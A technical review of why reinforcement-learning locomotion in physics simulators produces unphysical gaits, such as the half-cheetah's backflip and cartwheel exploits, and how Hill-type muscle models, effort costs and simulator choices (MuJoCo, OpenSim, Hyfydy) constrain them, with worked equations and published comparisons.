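# Muscle actuation and metabolic cost as constraints on unphysical gaits

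## What makes a simulated gait unphysical, and why muscles were proposed as a remedy

An unphysical gait is a simulated way of walking or running that scores well but depends on an error in the simulator, on forces or powers that no body can produce, or on actions that the score doesn't penalize. Such gaits appear when a learning algorithm controls a simulated body and is rewarded for moving forward, but has to discover how to do so. Animators, roboticists and biomechanists all run simulations like this. Biomechanists want to use them to plan surgery and design prostheses, and a gait that no patient could produce is of little use for either. One proposed remedy replaces the ideal motors at the joints with simulated muscles and penalizes the controller for effort or for metabolic energy, the chemical energy that muscles use.

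### The half-cheetah and its exploits

Some of the best-documented exploits come from a benchmark called the half-cheetah, a flat, two-legged body that can move only forward or backward in a vertical plane. It runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robotics. Six motors turn its thighs, shins and feet. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller for it by trial and error. At every time step the controller, called a policy, reads the state of the body (17 numbers, mostly joint angles and velocities) and sends a command to each motor. The simulator computes the next state, a formula returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the total reward rises. *Introspective Experience Replay* (2022) gives the usual formula:

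r = vₓ − 0.1 ‖a‖²

Here vₓ is forward speed and a is the list of six motor commands. A run lasts 1,000 steps. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) describes a version in which runs never end early, so a cheetah that falls over keeps collecting reward.

The half-cheetah is a torque-driven model, meaning that ideal motors turn its joints directly, each limited only by a fixed maximum torque. The reward formula penalizes motor use very lightly. Commands range from −1 to 1, so running all six motors at full torque subtracts 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 per step. The well-trained runner in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) collected a reward of about 9,670 over a run, or 9.7 per step, so the full-torque penalty would be about 6% of that. The formula has no term for posture, for which part of the body touches the ground,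 or for how hard it lands.

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, described a half-cheetah that learned to move forward lying on its back. Irpan's best guess is that random commands first made the body fall forward, which earned more reward than standing still. The policy learned to fall, then found that a single burst of large force produced a backflip and a little more reward. Once it was flipping every time, shuffling along on its back was easier to learn than getting up and running. Irpan does not count this as reward hacking, a term the essay uses only for clever solutions that outscore the intended one. The cheetah had reached a poor local optimum, where a better-scoring gait existed but the policy would have had to get through worse ones to find it.

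A second exploit did outscore the intended gait, by a wide margin. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used automatic search to tune the settings of PETS, an algorithm that learns a model of the body's dynamics and uses it to plan movements. Some of the tuned cheetahs learned to cartwheel without stopping. The five best in one search averaged a score of around 50,000, or 50 per step. If the reward is close to speed in metres per second, that is about 180 km/h, faster than any animal runs. Some cheetahs went so fast that the simulation stopped with a numerical overflow. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an account of the same work, shows a MuJoCo warning that the simulation had become unstable 40 simulated seconds into a run.

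One of the tuning methods never found the cartwheel, and its populations ended with ordinary running. A cheetah has to fall over before it can learn to roll, but the method kept replacing cheetahs that stumbled or fell with ones that ran better.

Engineers often deal with unphysical gaits by adjusting the task. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) reported that the half-cheetah tended to turn upside down as its speed rose. The remedy was to give the body's inclination more weight in the reward and to end any run in which the body tilted past 90 degrees. Such changes remove exploits that somebody has already seen but don't prevent new ones, which is much of the appeal of building the limits of a real body into the model.

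### Three kinds of fault

Simulated gaits can have three kinds of fault, which need different fixes. In a *simulator fault*, the computed physics is wrong and the controller exploits the error. In an *actuator fault*, the physics is right, but the joints deliver torque, power or switching speed that no real body could match. In a *cost fault*, a real body could make the movement, but it is wasteful, painful or unlike a human's, and the reward does not penalize that.

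Simulator faults have been a problem since the field began. Sims (1994), who evolved virtual creatures inside a physics simulation, warned that bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". *The surprising creativity of digital evolution* (2018) describes a later attempt to evolve swimmers. The simulator used Euler's method, which treats velocity and force as constant during each time step. The creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which made the errors accumulate and gave them free energy.

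A short calculation shows why quick twitching pays. Take a body part that swings like a mass on a spring, with position x, velocity v and angular frequency ω. With time step h, the simplest form of Euler's method computes

x′ = x + h v

v′ = v − h ω² x

The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x² and in reality stays constant, but under these two equations it grows by a factor of 1 + h²ω² at every step. With a step of one millisecond, a part that swings once per second gains about 4% in energy each second, and the energy of a part that swings ten times per second grows roughly fiftyfold each second.

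Contact between foot and ground is another source of error. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) ran one policy for a four-legged robot in more than one simulator. Under MuJoCo's default friction settings, the feet slid while the robot stood still. Raising one solver setting from 1 to 100 almost stopped the sliding, but only by giving the feet unrealistic traction.

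Simulators that are neural networks trained on recorded movement have the same weakness. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined policies trained inside such networks for the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. None of the 10,000 rows of recorded data contained a fall. The policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside the networks, but in all 80 episodes outside them.

Actuator faults come from ideal motors, which can deliver full torque at any joint speed. Mechanical power is torque times angular velocity, so a motor that always delivers 100 N·m supplies 200 W when the joint turns at 2 radians per second and 3,000 W, about four horsepower, at 30. An ideal motor can also switch from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other between one command and the next. Irpan describes a simulated two-segment arm whose untrained policy sent nearly the largest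 possible command to every joint. The arm spun at great speed, and training never corrected it. The cartwheeling cheetah probably combines a simulator fault, the overflow, with an actuator fault, since ideal motors can keep accelerating a body well beyond the speed at which muscles could no longer pull.

A simulated gait can be physically possible but waste energy, as when the simulated humanoid of Heess and colleagues flails its arms as it runs. *Training in Task Space to Speed Up and Guide Reinforcement Learning* describes the flailing as a probable local optimum and reports something similar from its own robot model. Physics and anatomy would allow a person to run this way, but people don't, presumably because it is tiring and does not help.

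### What muscles and effort costs could remove

A muscle-driven model moves using muscle-tendon units, which can only pull. Each muscle's force depends on its length, its shortening speed and its activation, which lags behind the incoming command. These properties are directly relevant to actuator faults because force drops as shortening speeds up, which limits power, and the activation lag prevents force from switching instantly.

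Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues (2018) made the case for muscles in *Learning to Run challenge*. They observed that RL had already trained complicated humanoids to move without expert knowledge, but that the resulting motion was not realistic. They conjectured that one reason might be the lack of biologically accurate actuators.

Adding muscles to a model doesn't stop it from hopping instead of walking, since people with real muscles can hop too. An effort cost, which is a penalty that grows with muscle activation, might remove the hopping, as might a metabolic cost, which estimates the chemical energy the muscles use. Both penalise flailing, but whether the resulting gait is human depends on whether people themselves minimise something close to the chosen cost, as modellers commonly assume. Denayer, Alfio and colleagues (2025), in *A PRISMA systematic review through time on predictive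 musculoskeletal simulations*, surveyed 114 papers and found an effort or energy term in 73% of those that used optimisation. Some painful movements, such as landing stiff-legged or forcing a knee past straight, may take little muscle activity. An effort cost would then barely penalise them, so modellers often add separate penalties for impact and overextension.

Neither muscles nor an effort penalty obviously fixes a simulator fault. Ground contact and time integration are not part of the muscle model, so a foot that gains energy from a contact error will gain it whatever actuates the leg. An effort penalty may even strengthen the incentive to exploit the fault, because the muscles need not produce energy that the simulator supplies by mistake. Muscles can help indirectly because their lag makes very fast twitching harder, and the swimmers' exploit depended on fast twitching. But a muscle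 model also adds equations, each of which can introduce numerical error.

### Human walking in outline

A gait cycle runs from the moment one foot strikes the ground until the same foot strikes it again. In comfortable walking it lasts a little over a second. Each leg spends about 60% of the cycle in stance, with its foot on the ground, and about 40% in swing, with its foot in the air. The two stances overlap, so both feet are on the ground twice per cycle, for roughly 10% of the cycle each time. In running, the stances do not overlap, and the body is briefly airborne between them. Adults who choose their own pace walk at around 1.2 to 1.3 m/s, close to the speed that uses the least energy per unit distance.

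The ground reaction force (GRF) is the force that the ground exerts on the foot. In human walking its vertical part has two peaks per step, each somewhat above body weight, with a dip between them. Newton's second law explains the shape. While one foot carries the body, the vertical force is

F = m (g + a)

where m is body mass, g is gravitational acceleration and a is the upward acceleration of the body's centre of mass. Early in stance the leg stops the body's descent and turns it upward, so the force exceeds body weight, and it does so again as the foot pushes off. In between, the body vaults over a nearly straight leg along an arc. At 1.25 m/s over a leg 0.9 m long, the downward acceleration at the top of the arc is 1.25²/0.9, or about 1.7 m/s², and the force drops to about 82% of body weight. Simulated walkers often miss this curve. Denayer and colleagues found that predicted vertical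 forces show large spikes at the moment of impact, and they note that modellers seldom calibrate the contact between foot and ground.

### Predictive simulation and its software

A predictive simulation generates movement from a body model and an objective, without following recorded motion. Denayer and colleagues also include studies that use recordings to start the search or tune a controller, and they concede that the line between tracking and prediction can be hard to draw. RL can produce such a simulation, but trajectory optimisation is more common. It finds the body states x(t) and muscle commands u(t) that minimise a total cost for a single movement. The states must obey the model's equations of motion, every command must stay between 0 and 1, and the movement must meet the task, for example by repeating every cycle at a set speed. The result is a schedule of commands for that one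 movement, whereas RL yields a policy that can respond when something changes. In 2001, trajectory optimisation of walking with 54 muscles took 10,000 hours of processor time, but a more recent simulation with 92 muscles took 36 minutes. RL on muscle-driven bodies still tends to need between a few hours and several days.

OpenSim is the usual simulator in biomechanics. It is free and open-source and has many validated body models. Its detailed models of muscles and ground contact make it slow, which matters for RL because training needs many trials.

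MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, came from the company Roboti. According to Google DeepMind's *Overview*, DeepMind acquired it in October 2021 and released the source code in May 2022. Its speed and handling of contact made it a standard tool for RL.

*MyoSuite* (Caggiano, Wang and colleagues, 2022) provides muscle-driven models that run in MuJoCo. Its elbow and hand models, converted from OpenSim, ran 70 to 4,000 times as fast as the originals, mostly because they use a simplified muscle model. The 2022 release included only a finger, an elbow and a hand, but later releases added legs.

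Hyfydy is a commercial simulator by Thomas Geijtenbeek, who also wrote SCONE, a free program for predictive simulation. 80 Level's *Neat Real-Time Interaction With Musculoskeletal Model* reports that Hyfydy runs about 100 times as fast as OpenSim with the same muscle and contact models.

### The 2017 Learning to Run contest

RL on muscle-driven bodies became popular with the 2017 Learning to Run contest, which drew 442 teams and 2,154 submissions. The organisers, Kidziński and colleagues, supplied a two-dimensional OpenSim body with 18 muscles. Every 10 milliseconds, a policy sent each muscle an excitation, the signal that drives its activation. The score was the distance covered in ten seconds minus a penalty for straining the ligaments. An early mistake had made this penalty too small. The best entry scored 45.97, or roughly 4.6 m/s.

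Afterwards the organisers compared the leading gaits with recordings of 20 people running at 4 m/s. The simulated hips swung through too large a range. The knees were too bent when the foot landed, and they bent most at about 80% of the gait cycle, compared with 65% in the human runners. The organisers suspected that some of the excess hip motion came from the flat model, which cannot swing a leg out sideways. The score also did not penalise muscle effort, and they suggested adding a term for energy expenditure to the reward. The contest had no torque-driven entries for comparison, so it could not show how much the muscles had helped.

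## Building the muscle model, and what each part forbids

The 18 muscles of the Learning to Run body were Hill-type muscles, like almost all simulated muscles. A Hill-type model represents a muscle as a line between its attachments on the bones, without simulating the tissue, and computes how hard that line pulls using curves fitted to laboratory measurements. The formula has several parts, and most of them prevent the muscle from doing something an ideal motor can do.

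The ideal motor itself needs only one equation. Wochner, Schumacher and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Muscles*, write it as

τ = τ_max u

where τ is the torque at the joint, τ_max is a fixed limit and u is a command between −1 and 1. The angle of the joint, its speed and the previous command make no difference.

### The force equation

A full Hill-type muscle pulls with a force

F = F₀ [ a · f_L(L) · f_V(V) + f_P(L) + β V ] cos α

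The symbols have these meanings:

- F₀ is the maximum isometric force, the most the muscle can actively pull while its length stays constant.
- a is the activation, from 0 to 1.
- L is the length of the muscle fibres divided by L₀, the optimal length at which they pull hardest.
- V is the speed at which the fibres lengthen, divided by their maximum shortening speed v_max L₀. It is negative when they shorten and reaches −1 at the maximum speed.
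- f_L and f_V are the force-length and force-velocity curves, which scale the active force.
- f_P is the passive force, which appears when something stretches the fibres.
- β is a small damping coefficient.
- α is the pennation angle, the angle between the fibres and the tendon.

MuJoCo sets both β and α to zero, which leaves

F = F₀ [ a · f_L(L) · f_V(V) + f_P(L) ]

In this version every factor is zero or positive, and MuJoCo clamps each excitation to between 0 and 1. The muscle can therefore pull or go slack but never push. A joint that one motor could turn both ways needs at least two muscles, on opposite sides.

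If the modeller doesn't know F₀, MuJoCo estimates it by dividing a constant by the joint acceleration that one newton of force from that muscle would cause. This assumes that larger muscles move heavier parts of the body.

### Excitation and activation

The controller sends each muscle an excitation u, and the activation a follows with a lag. In a real muscle the lag comes from calcium, which has to flood the fibres before they can pull and which the fibres must pump away again before they relax. MuJoCo's documentation gives the equation as

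da/dt = (u − a) / T

T = T_up (0.5 + 1.5a) when u is greater than a

T = T_down / (0.5 + 1.5a) otherwise

The defaults are T_up = 0.01 s and T_down = 0.04 s, the same as in OpenSim. Because T depends on the activation, it ranges from 5 to 20 milliseconds when activation is rising and from 20 to 80 milliseconds when it is falling.

Suppose a relaxed muscle receives full excitation, so that a starts at 0 and u = 1. Rearranging the equation and integrating gives the time to reach an activation of 0.9:

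t = 0.01 × [ −2 ln(1 − a) − 1.5a ] = 0.01 × (4.605 − 1.35) ≈ 0.033 s

If the excitation then drops to zero, the time for a fully active muscle to fall to 0.1 is

t = 0.04 × 2 ln 3.25 ≈ 0.094 s

The muscle takes about 33 ms to switch on and about 94 ms to switch off. It reaches half activation after about 6 ms when switching on and about 18 ms when switching off.

This lag rules out instant torque reversal. For example, two equally strong muscles might act on opposite sides of a stationary joint, one fully active and the other relaxed. If their excitations swap, the net torque passes through zero after about 11 ms, when both muscles are at about 64% activation. It reaches 90% of its full value in the other direction only after about 96 ms.

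Rapid twitching loses more torque. If the controller switches the two muscles fully on and off in alternation every 10 ms, each activation settles into a range between about 0.53 and 0.76. The net torque then swings by only 23% of the maximum in either direction, while a motor under the same commands would swing by 100%. Both muscles also stay more than half active, which an effort cost can penalise.

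The time constants matter as much as the equation. Wochner and colleagues' simplified muscle for MuJoCo uses a time constant of 0.01 s for both activation and deactivation, so its activation falls from 1 to 0.1 in 23 ms, about four times as fast as in MuJoCo's default muscle.

In *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the activation time constant T_up in a 416-muscle body trained to imitate recorded human motion. Setting it to 0.001 s produced stiffer movement. Setting it to 0.05 s gave smoother control and better vertical jumps, although a muscle with that constant needs 163 ms to reach 90% activation. They suspect that the slower response made training more stable, but they note that measurements on real muscle put the upper limit at roughly 0.015 s, so the setting that improved the movement is slower than any human muscle.

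### Force and length

Muscle force comes from two kinds of protein filament that slide past each other and pull where they overlap. If the fibres are very short or very long, the overlap is poor, so the active force peaks at L = 1 and falls on both sides. Since joint angle sets muscle length, a muscle cannot deliver full torque at every angle.

MuJoCo builds this curve from quadratic pieces. DeepMind's *Source code for mujoco.mjx._src.support* (2023), which belongs to a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, contains the exact formula. With the default limits of 0.5 and 1.6, the formula between L = 0.75 and L = 1 is

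f_L = 1 − ½ [(1 − L) / 0.25]²

The factor is 1 at L = 1, 0.68 at L = 0.8 and 0.5 at L = 0.75, and it reaches zero at L = 0.5 and L = 1.6. DeepMind's (2021) script for plotting MuJoCo's muscle curves adds a small extra hump, so it gives about 0.65 at L = 0.75, where the engine computes 0.5. Exact torques require the engine's formula.

Applying the curve requires L₀ and the tendon length, which modellers seldom know. During compilation, MuJoCo pulls each muscle in and out in a heavily damped trial simulation to find the shortest and longest paths the skeleton allows. It then calculates L₀ and the tendon length by matching those extremes to an operating range for L, by default 0.75 to 1.05.

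If a muscle's path varies between 50.0 and 58.4 cm, for example, its optimal length is the 8.4 cm of travel divided by 0.3, or 28 cm, and its tendon is 29 cm long. For a muscle that straightens the knee, 28 cm is far too long, because the real fibres measure roughly 10 cm. The default gives a usable muscle without measurements, but not an anatomically accurate one.

MuJoCo's developers warn that a muscle's operating range affects its force more than the exact shape of the curve does, and that for many muscles nobody has measured that range. They say they want "to discourage people from believing too strongly in their models".

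Some simulators use wider curves, so joint angle limits torque less. OpenSim's *Characteristic Musculotendon Curves* cautions that the 2003 Thelen muscle model can produce active force at lengths far outside the range of a human sarcomere, the basic contractile unit of a muscle fibre.

### Force and speed

Fibres that shorten quickly pull less, and at their maximum shortening speed they do not pull at all. For a shortening muscle, MuJoCo uses

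f_V = (1 + V)²

If something stretches the active muscle instead, the force rises above F₀, up to 1.2 F₀ by default. This curve keeps the muscle from producing full torque at every speed, and so limits its power. The power of a shortening muscle is proportional to −V(1 + V)², which peaks at one third of the maximum speed, where the muscle delivers about 15% of the product of its maximum force and maximum speed.

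How strict the limit is at the joint depends on three numbers. A muscle with lever length r goes slack when the joint turns faster than

ω_max = v_max L₀ / r

The parameter v_max is in optimal lengths per second, so it gives a sensible top speed only with a sensible L₀. MuJoCo's default is 1.5. *Step 3* of the documentation for MyoConverter, which converts OpenSim models to MuJoCo, sets it to 10 for every muscle. With r = 4 cm, the default of 1.5 and the inferred 28 cm fibre give a top speed of 10.5 radians per second, while 10 and a 10 cm fibre give 25. Mixing these pairs is dangerous because with 1.5 and the short fibre the muscle stops pulling before the joint reaches 4 radians per second, and with 10 and the long fibre it keeps pulling up to 70, which hardly limits the motion.

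MyoConverter avoids some of this by refitting each muscle's operating range, maximum active force and maximum passive force to match the original OpenSim muscle. Copying only the value of 10 into a default MuJoCo muscle does not make these corrections.

### Passive force and fibre angle

A muscle resists stretching even without activation. In MuJoCo this passive force starts at L = 1, grows quadratically to 0.65 F₀ at L = 1.3, and then rises linearly to 1.95 F₀ at L = 1.6. (DeepMind's plotting script shows 1.3 F₀ at L = 1.6.) Passive force slows a muscle-driven joint before it reaches its hard stop, whereas a motor-driven joint swings freely until it hits the stop. Because the force depends only on length, it returns the energy stored in the stretch.

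With the default operating range, though, L never exceeds 1.05 inside the joint's normal range. Passive force there is at most 2% of F₀, so it does very little to limit movement.

In many muscles the fibres meet the tendon at an angle α. Only the part of their force along the tendon reaches the bone, hence the factor cos α. The angle grows as the fibres shorten, because the muscle keeps roughly the same thickness. Fibres that meet the tendon at 20 degrees at their optimal length transmit 94% of their force. When they shorten to 60% of that length, the angle is about 35 degrees and they transmit 82%.

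Pennation reduces force but increases speed, since the tendon end moves 1 / cos α times as fast as the fibres. It therefore adjusts the other limits slightly but does not add a new one. MuJoCo leaves pennation out, and its developers suggest scaling down the maximum force and adjusting the operating range instead.

### From pull to torque

A muscle turns a joint through its moment arm r, the lever length that converts pull into torque. The moment arm follows from the geometry of the muscle's path. If the muscle pulls with force F and its path shortens by a small amount while the joint turns by a small angle, the work done on both sides must be equal. It follows that

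r = −dℓ/dθ

where ℓ is the length of the whole path and θ is the joint angle. A path that shortens by 4 mm when the joint turns by 0.1 radians has a moment arm of 4 cm. The torque at the joint is the sum over all the muscles that cross it:

τ = r₁F₁ + r₂F₂ + …

Muscles that pull in opposite directions have moment arms of opposite sign. The moment arm changes with joint angle as the muscle's path slides over bone, which is a second reason torque depends on posture.

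MuJoCo computes moment arms this way, as the rate of change of path length with each joint angle. To find the path quickly, it lets tendons wrap only around spheres and infinitely long cylinders, and it requires a fixed point between any two of these shapes. OpenSim also allows other shapes, so the developers call wrapping the hardest part of converting an OpenSim model and say it needs some manual work. Li, Wang and colleagues had to find and correct irregular jumps in muscle behaviour while assembling their 416-muscle body.

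Many muscles cross two joints, so exciting one produces torque at both. The controller cannot choose the two torques separately, as it could with ideal motors, unless other muscles cancel the unwanted part.

For a given posture and speed, the torque depends linearly on the activations, because the activation *a* appears only once in the force equation. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RLMuscle*, use this property to train a network that converts desired torques into activations for 284 muscles. They want to animate muscles that bulge and deform in three dimensions, but during training they use the one-dimensional Hill model because it is fast. They run the three-dimensional simulation only once, after the controller has learned the movement.

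### One joint, worked through

An example that combines the parts is a knee that bends from 0 degrees (straight) to 120 degrees. One muscle straightens it, with a constant moment arm of 4 cm and a maximum force of 5,000 N, the value Wochner and colleagues used for the muscles of their two-legged model. The muscle can produce at most 5,000 N × 0.04 m = 200 N·m of torque. The motor used for comparison has a fixed torque limit of 200 N·m.

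With MuJoCo's default operating range, the muscle is shortest when the knee is straight, and its length is

L = 0.75 + 0.3 × (θ / 120°)

This gives L = 1.0 at 100 degrees and 0.8 at 20 degrees, so f_L is 1 and 0.68 respectively. As above, the muscle travels 8.4 cm, L₀ is 28 cm, and the top speed is 10.5 radians per second. If the knee straightens at 5 radians per second, then V = −5 / 10.5 ≈ −0.48 and f_V = 0.52² ≈ 0.27. Passive force is zero at both angles. The table assumes full activation.

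| Knee angle | Speed of straightening | f_L | f_V | Muscle torque | Motor torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100° | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 200 N·m | 200 N·m |
| 100° | 5 rad/s | 1.00 | 0.27 | 55 N·m | 200 N·m |
| 20° | 0 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 136 N·m | 200 N·m |
| 20° | 5 rad/s | 0.68 | 0.27 | 37 N·m | 200 N·m |

At 5 radians per second, the motor supplies 1,000 W at either angle, while the muscle supplies about 273 W at 100 degrees and 186 W at 20 degrees. The muscle can supply at most about 310 W, and it supplies no power beyond 10.5 radians per second. A motor with the same torque limit would supply 2,100 W at that speed.

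The muscle is stronger than the motor only when it resists being stretched. If an outside force bends the knee at 5 radians per second, f_V is 1.2 and the torque at 100 degrees is 240 N·m. Real muscles also resist stretching with more force than they can produce while shortening.

These results depend considerably on the parameters. If the true operating range were 0.9 to 1.2 instead of 0.75 to 1.05, the muscle could produce 196 N·m at 20 degrees instead of 136. If v_max were 10 and nothing else changed, the torque at 100 degrees and 5 radians per second would be 172 N·m instead of 55, and the muscle would behave much more like the motor.

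### Rigid and compliant tendons

So far the example has assumed a rigid tendon. The path from bone to bone consists of fibres and tendon in series, so

ℓ = ℓ_M cos α + ℓ_T

where ℓ_M is the length of the fibres and ℓ_T that of the tendon. If ℓ_T is constant, the joint angles determine the fibre length at once and the joint velocities determine the fibre speed. The simulator inserts both into the force equation and has its answer.

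A compliant tendon stretches under load, so the joint angles fix only the sum. Fibres and tendon must pull equally hard, which gives a second condition:

[ a · f_L(L) · f_V(V) + f_P(L) + β V ] cos α = f_T(ℓ_T)

where f_T is the tendon's force as a fraction of F₀. The simulator now has to store the fibre length as an additional state variable for each muscle. At each step it subtracts the fibre length from the path length to get the stretch of the tendon, and looks up the tendon force. It then finds the fibre speed V that balances the equation and uses that speed to update the fibre length. A body with 90 muscles has 180 muscle states instead of 90.

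The simulation also needs a starting length for each fibre. OpenSim searches for the length at which the fibre and tendon forces match, and divides the speed of the whole muscle-tendon unit between fibre and tendon according to their stiffness.

This extra state variable can make the simulation numerically stiff, which means that one quantity changes so fast that the whole simulation must take tiny steps to stay stable. Suppose a muscle has fibres 5 cm long with a maximum speed of 0.5 m/s, and a tendon that stretches 1 cm at full force. When the fibre is slightly out of balance, the tendon pulls it back and the force-velocity curve resists. Ignoring the springiness of the fibre itself, the imbalance dies away with a time constant of

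0.04 a seconds

A fully active muscle settles with a time constant of about 40 ms, which falls to 0.4 ms at 1% activation. A simple explicit integrator, which computes each step only from present values, becomes unstable if its step exceeds twice the time constant, or 0.8 ms at 1% activation. A shorter tendon that stretches only 1 mm at full force would reduce this limit to 0.08 ms. At zero activation the force-velocity term vanishes and the equation no longer determines the fibre speed.

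Fibre damping solves this last problem. A damping coefficient β of 0.1 adds 2 ms to the time constant of the first muscle at any activation. OpenSim's *Millard 2012 Muscle Models* describes a family of muscles with the curves given above and an elastic tendon, and Hyfydy's muscles follow the same design, including damping. Damping doesn't remove every difficulty, and *Numerical instability of Hill-type muscle models* (Yeo, Verheul and colleagues, 2023) reviews the subject.

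A compliant tendon is worth this trouble because it stores energy. The tendon above stores roughly ½ × 5,000 × 0.01 = 25 J when 5,000 N stretches it by 1 cm, enough to lift a 70 kg person by 3.6 cm. It can also return the energy faster than the fibres could deliver it. A tendon that recoils by 1 cm in 50 ms adds 0.2 m/s to the muscle's shortening speed, or 5 radians per second at a joint with a moment arm of 4 cm. Meanwhile, the fibres can shorten slowly, which lets them produce more force.

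A rigid tendon therefore cannot store and release elastic energy as real tendons do. Li, Wang and colleagues ran into this when simulating vertical jumps in MuJoCo, whose tendons do not stretch. To make up for the missing energy, they multiplied every muscle's maximum force by five, which would raise the limit in the knee example from 200 to 1,000 N·m. The body could then jump, but its muscles were stronger than a human's.

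### What each simulator includes

In *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations* (2023), Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues trained walking controllers in both Hyfydy and MuJoCo and listed how the two differ. The table adds OpenSim with the Millard muscle to that comparison. Its last column explains why MuJoCo and MyoSuite omit certain features, usually for speed.

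| | OpenSim | Hyfydy | MuJoCo / MyoSuite | Reason for the omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tendon | Compliant, with a rigid option | Compliant | Rigid | No fibre length to solve for, so the simulation is faster and more stable |
| Pennation | Varies with fibre length | Varies with fibre length | None | Saves computation; a lower maximum force approximates it |
| Fibre damping | Yes | Yes | None | With a rigid tendon the joints set the fibre speed, so there is no equation to stabilise |
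| Integration step | Variable, with error control | Variable, with error control; about 0.00014 s on average for a 90-muscle body | Fixed; 0.001 s in MyoSuite | Fewer steps per simulated second |

The difference in steps is about sevenfold. A variable-step simulator estimates its error and shortens the step where the error grows, for example when a foot lands. A fixed-step simulator has no such check, so the modeller must choose a step short enough for the moment when the error is largest. MuJoCo's developers call the time step perhaps the most important parameter a user can adjust.

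MuJoCo's default method computes the new velocity first and uses it to update the position. This is much more stable than the simplest form of Euler's method, which gave the evolved swimmers free energy. MuJoCo still updates activation with a plain explicit step, but this is safe with the default constants because the shortest time constant is 5 ms and the step in MyoSuite is 1 ms.

MuJoCo's developers defend the rigid tendon because real tendons are quite stiff. They suggest approximating a compliant tendon by stretching the force-length curve, which a modeller can do by shortening the muscle's operating range. This can give roughly the right force at each joint angle, but the curve only scales active force and cannot store energy from one part of a stride for use in another.

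The effect of the omissions on walking is less clear. Schumacher and colleagues used the same reward on a 90-muscle body in Hyfydy and an 80-muscle body in MuJoCo. The average simulated joint angles and ground forces stayed within one standard deviation of human recordings for 50% of the gait cycle with the Hyfydy body and 43% with the MuJoCo body. The MuJoCo walker also swayed sideways and lacked the two peaks in vertical ground reaction force. The researchers suggest that compliant tendons may help explain the Hyfydy body's more natural gait.

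The comparison cannot confirm this, because the two bodies also differed in muscle geometry, foot shape and contact model. A simpler 22-muscle body, also in Hyfydy, scored 73%, so the choice of body changed the score by more than the gap between the simulators. Li, Wang and colleagues' body has rigid tendons and no pennation, yet it produced the two peaks when it imitated recorded walking. Rigid tendons therefore do not prevent a human-like force curve, though they may make it harder for a controller to find one without recordings to imitate.

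## Deciding between muscles and joint torques

A muscle model takes more work to build and run than joint torques, because a muscle-driven leg needs several times as many commands and every muscle needs a strength, a length and a path. Testing whether muscles produce better movement requires changing the actuator while keeping the body, the task and the training the same, as several groups have done over the past decade. In some of their experiments the controller copies a recorded movement, which tests how faithfully each actuator can reproduce it. Only experiments in which the controller has to find its own movement can test whether muscles steer it away from unphysical gaits.

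### Copying a gait with four kinds of command

Peng and van de Panne (2017), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, trained policies for three flat bodies: a two-legged walker with 7 segments, a raptor with 19 and a dog with 21. The reward measured how closely the body followed a reference gait. Network size, training length (about six days of simulated time) and control rate (60 commands per second) stayed the same, and only the meaning of the command changed. It could be a torque, a set of muscle activations, a target joint speed or a target joint angle. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which acts like a spring and a damper at the joint, turned each target angle θ* into a torque:

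τ = k_p (θ* − θ) − k_d θ̇

Here k_p is the stiffness of the spring and k_d the strength of the damper. The table gives the scores for four of the seven motions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Motion | Torque | Muscles | Target angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walk | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Two-legged run | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Raptor run | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Dog bound | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

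Muscles scored higher than torque on six of the seven motions, and target angles scored higher than muscles on six. Peng and van de Panne attribute this to local feedback. A spring or a muscle reacts as soon as the joint moves, whereas a torque stays constant until the next command.

However, the researchers tuned the muscles for each body and each motion, which took about 50 hours every time. The two-legged walker had 114 adjustable muscle parameters. Because each set of muscles was fitted to one gait, the scores are weak evidence of how anatomically realistic muscles would perform.

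The torque-driven dog also found an exploit, even though it was rewarded for imitation. It jittered unnaturally but coped surprisingly well with bumpy ground. An episode ended early only if the dog's trunk touched the ground for an extended time, and Peng and van de Panne suspect that the jitter kept the trunk from staying on the ground long enough to count as a fall.

### Torque limits learned from muscles

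*Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation* (Jiang, Van Wouwe and colleagues, 2019) replaces the fixed torque limit of an ideal motor with one learned from a muscle model. The simulated body keeps its simple motors but can use only torques that its muscles could produce.

They started from an OpenSim model of the legs and trunk with 92 muscle-tendon units. For a given set of joint angles q and joint speeds q̇, a combination of torques τ is feasible if some set of activations between 0 and 1 produces it. If none does, a function R(q, q̇, τ) returns the smallest correction that makes the torques feasible. Computing R exactly means solving an optimisation problem at every step. The researchers solved it in advance for a million random combinations and trained a small neural network to reproduce the answers. During a simulation, the body receives

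τ − R(q, q̇, τ)

instead of the torque that the policy requested.

A second network estimates effort. Many activation patterns give the same torques, and the network returns the cost of the cheapest one:

E(q, q̇, τ) = min w · a, over all activations a that produce τ

The weights w are the maximum forces of the muscles, so a large muscle costs more to activate than a small one.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, minimising effort over torques and minimising it over activations have the same optimal value. Any feasible sequence of torques can be produced by a lowest-effort sequence of activations, which moves the body in the same way with the same effort. Conversely, any sequence of activations produces torques whose effort E is no higher than that of the activations.

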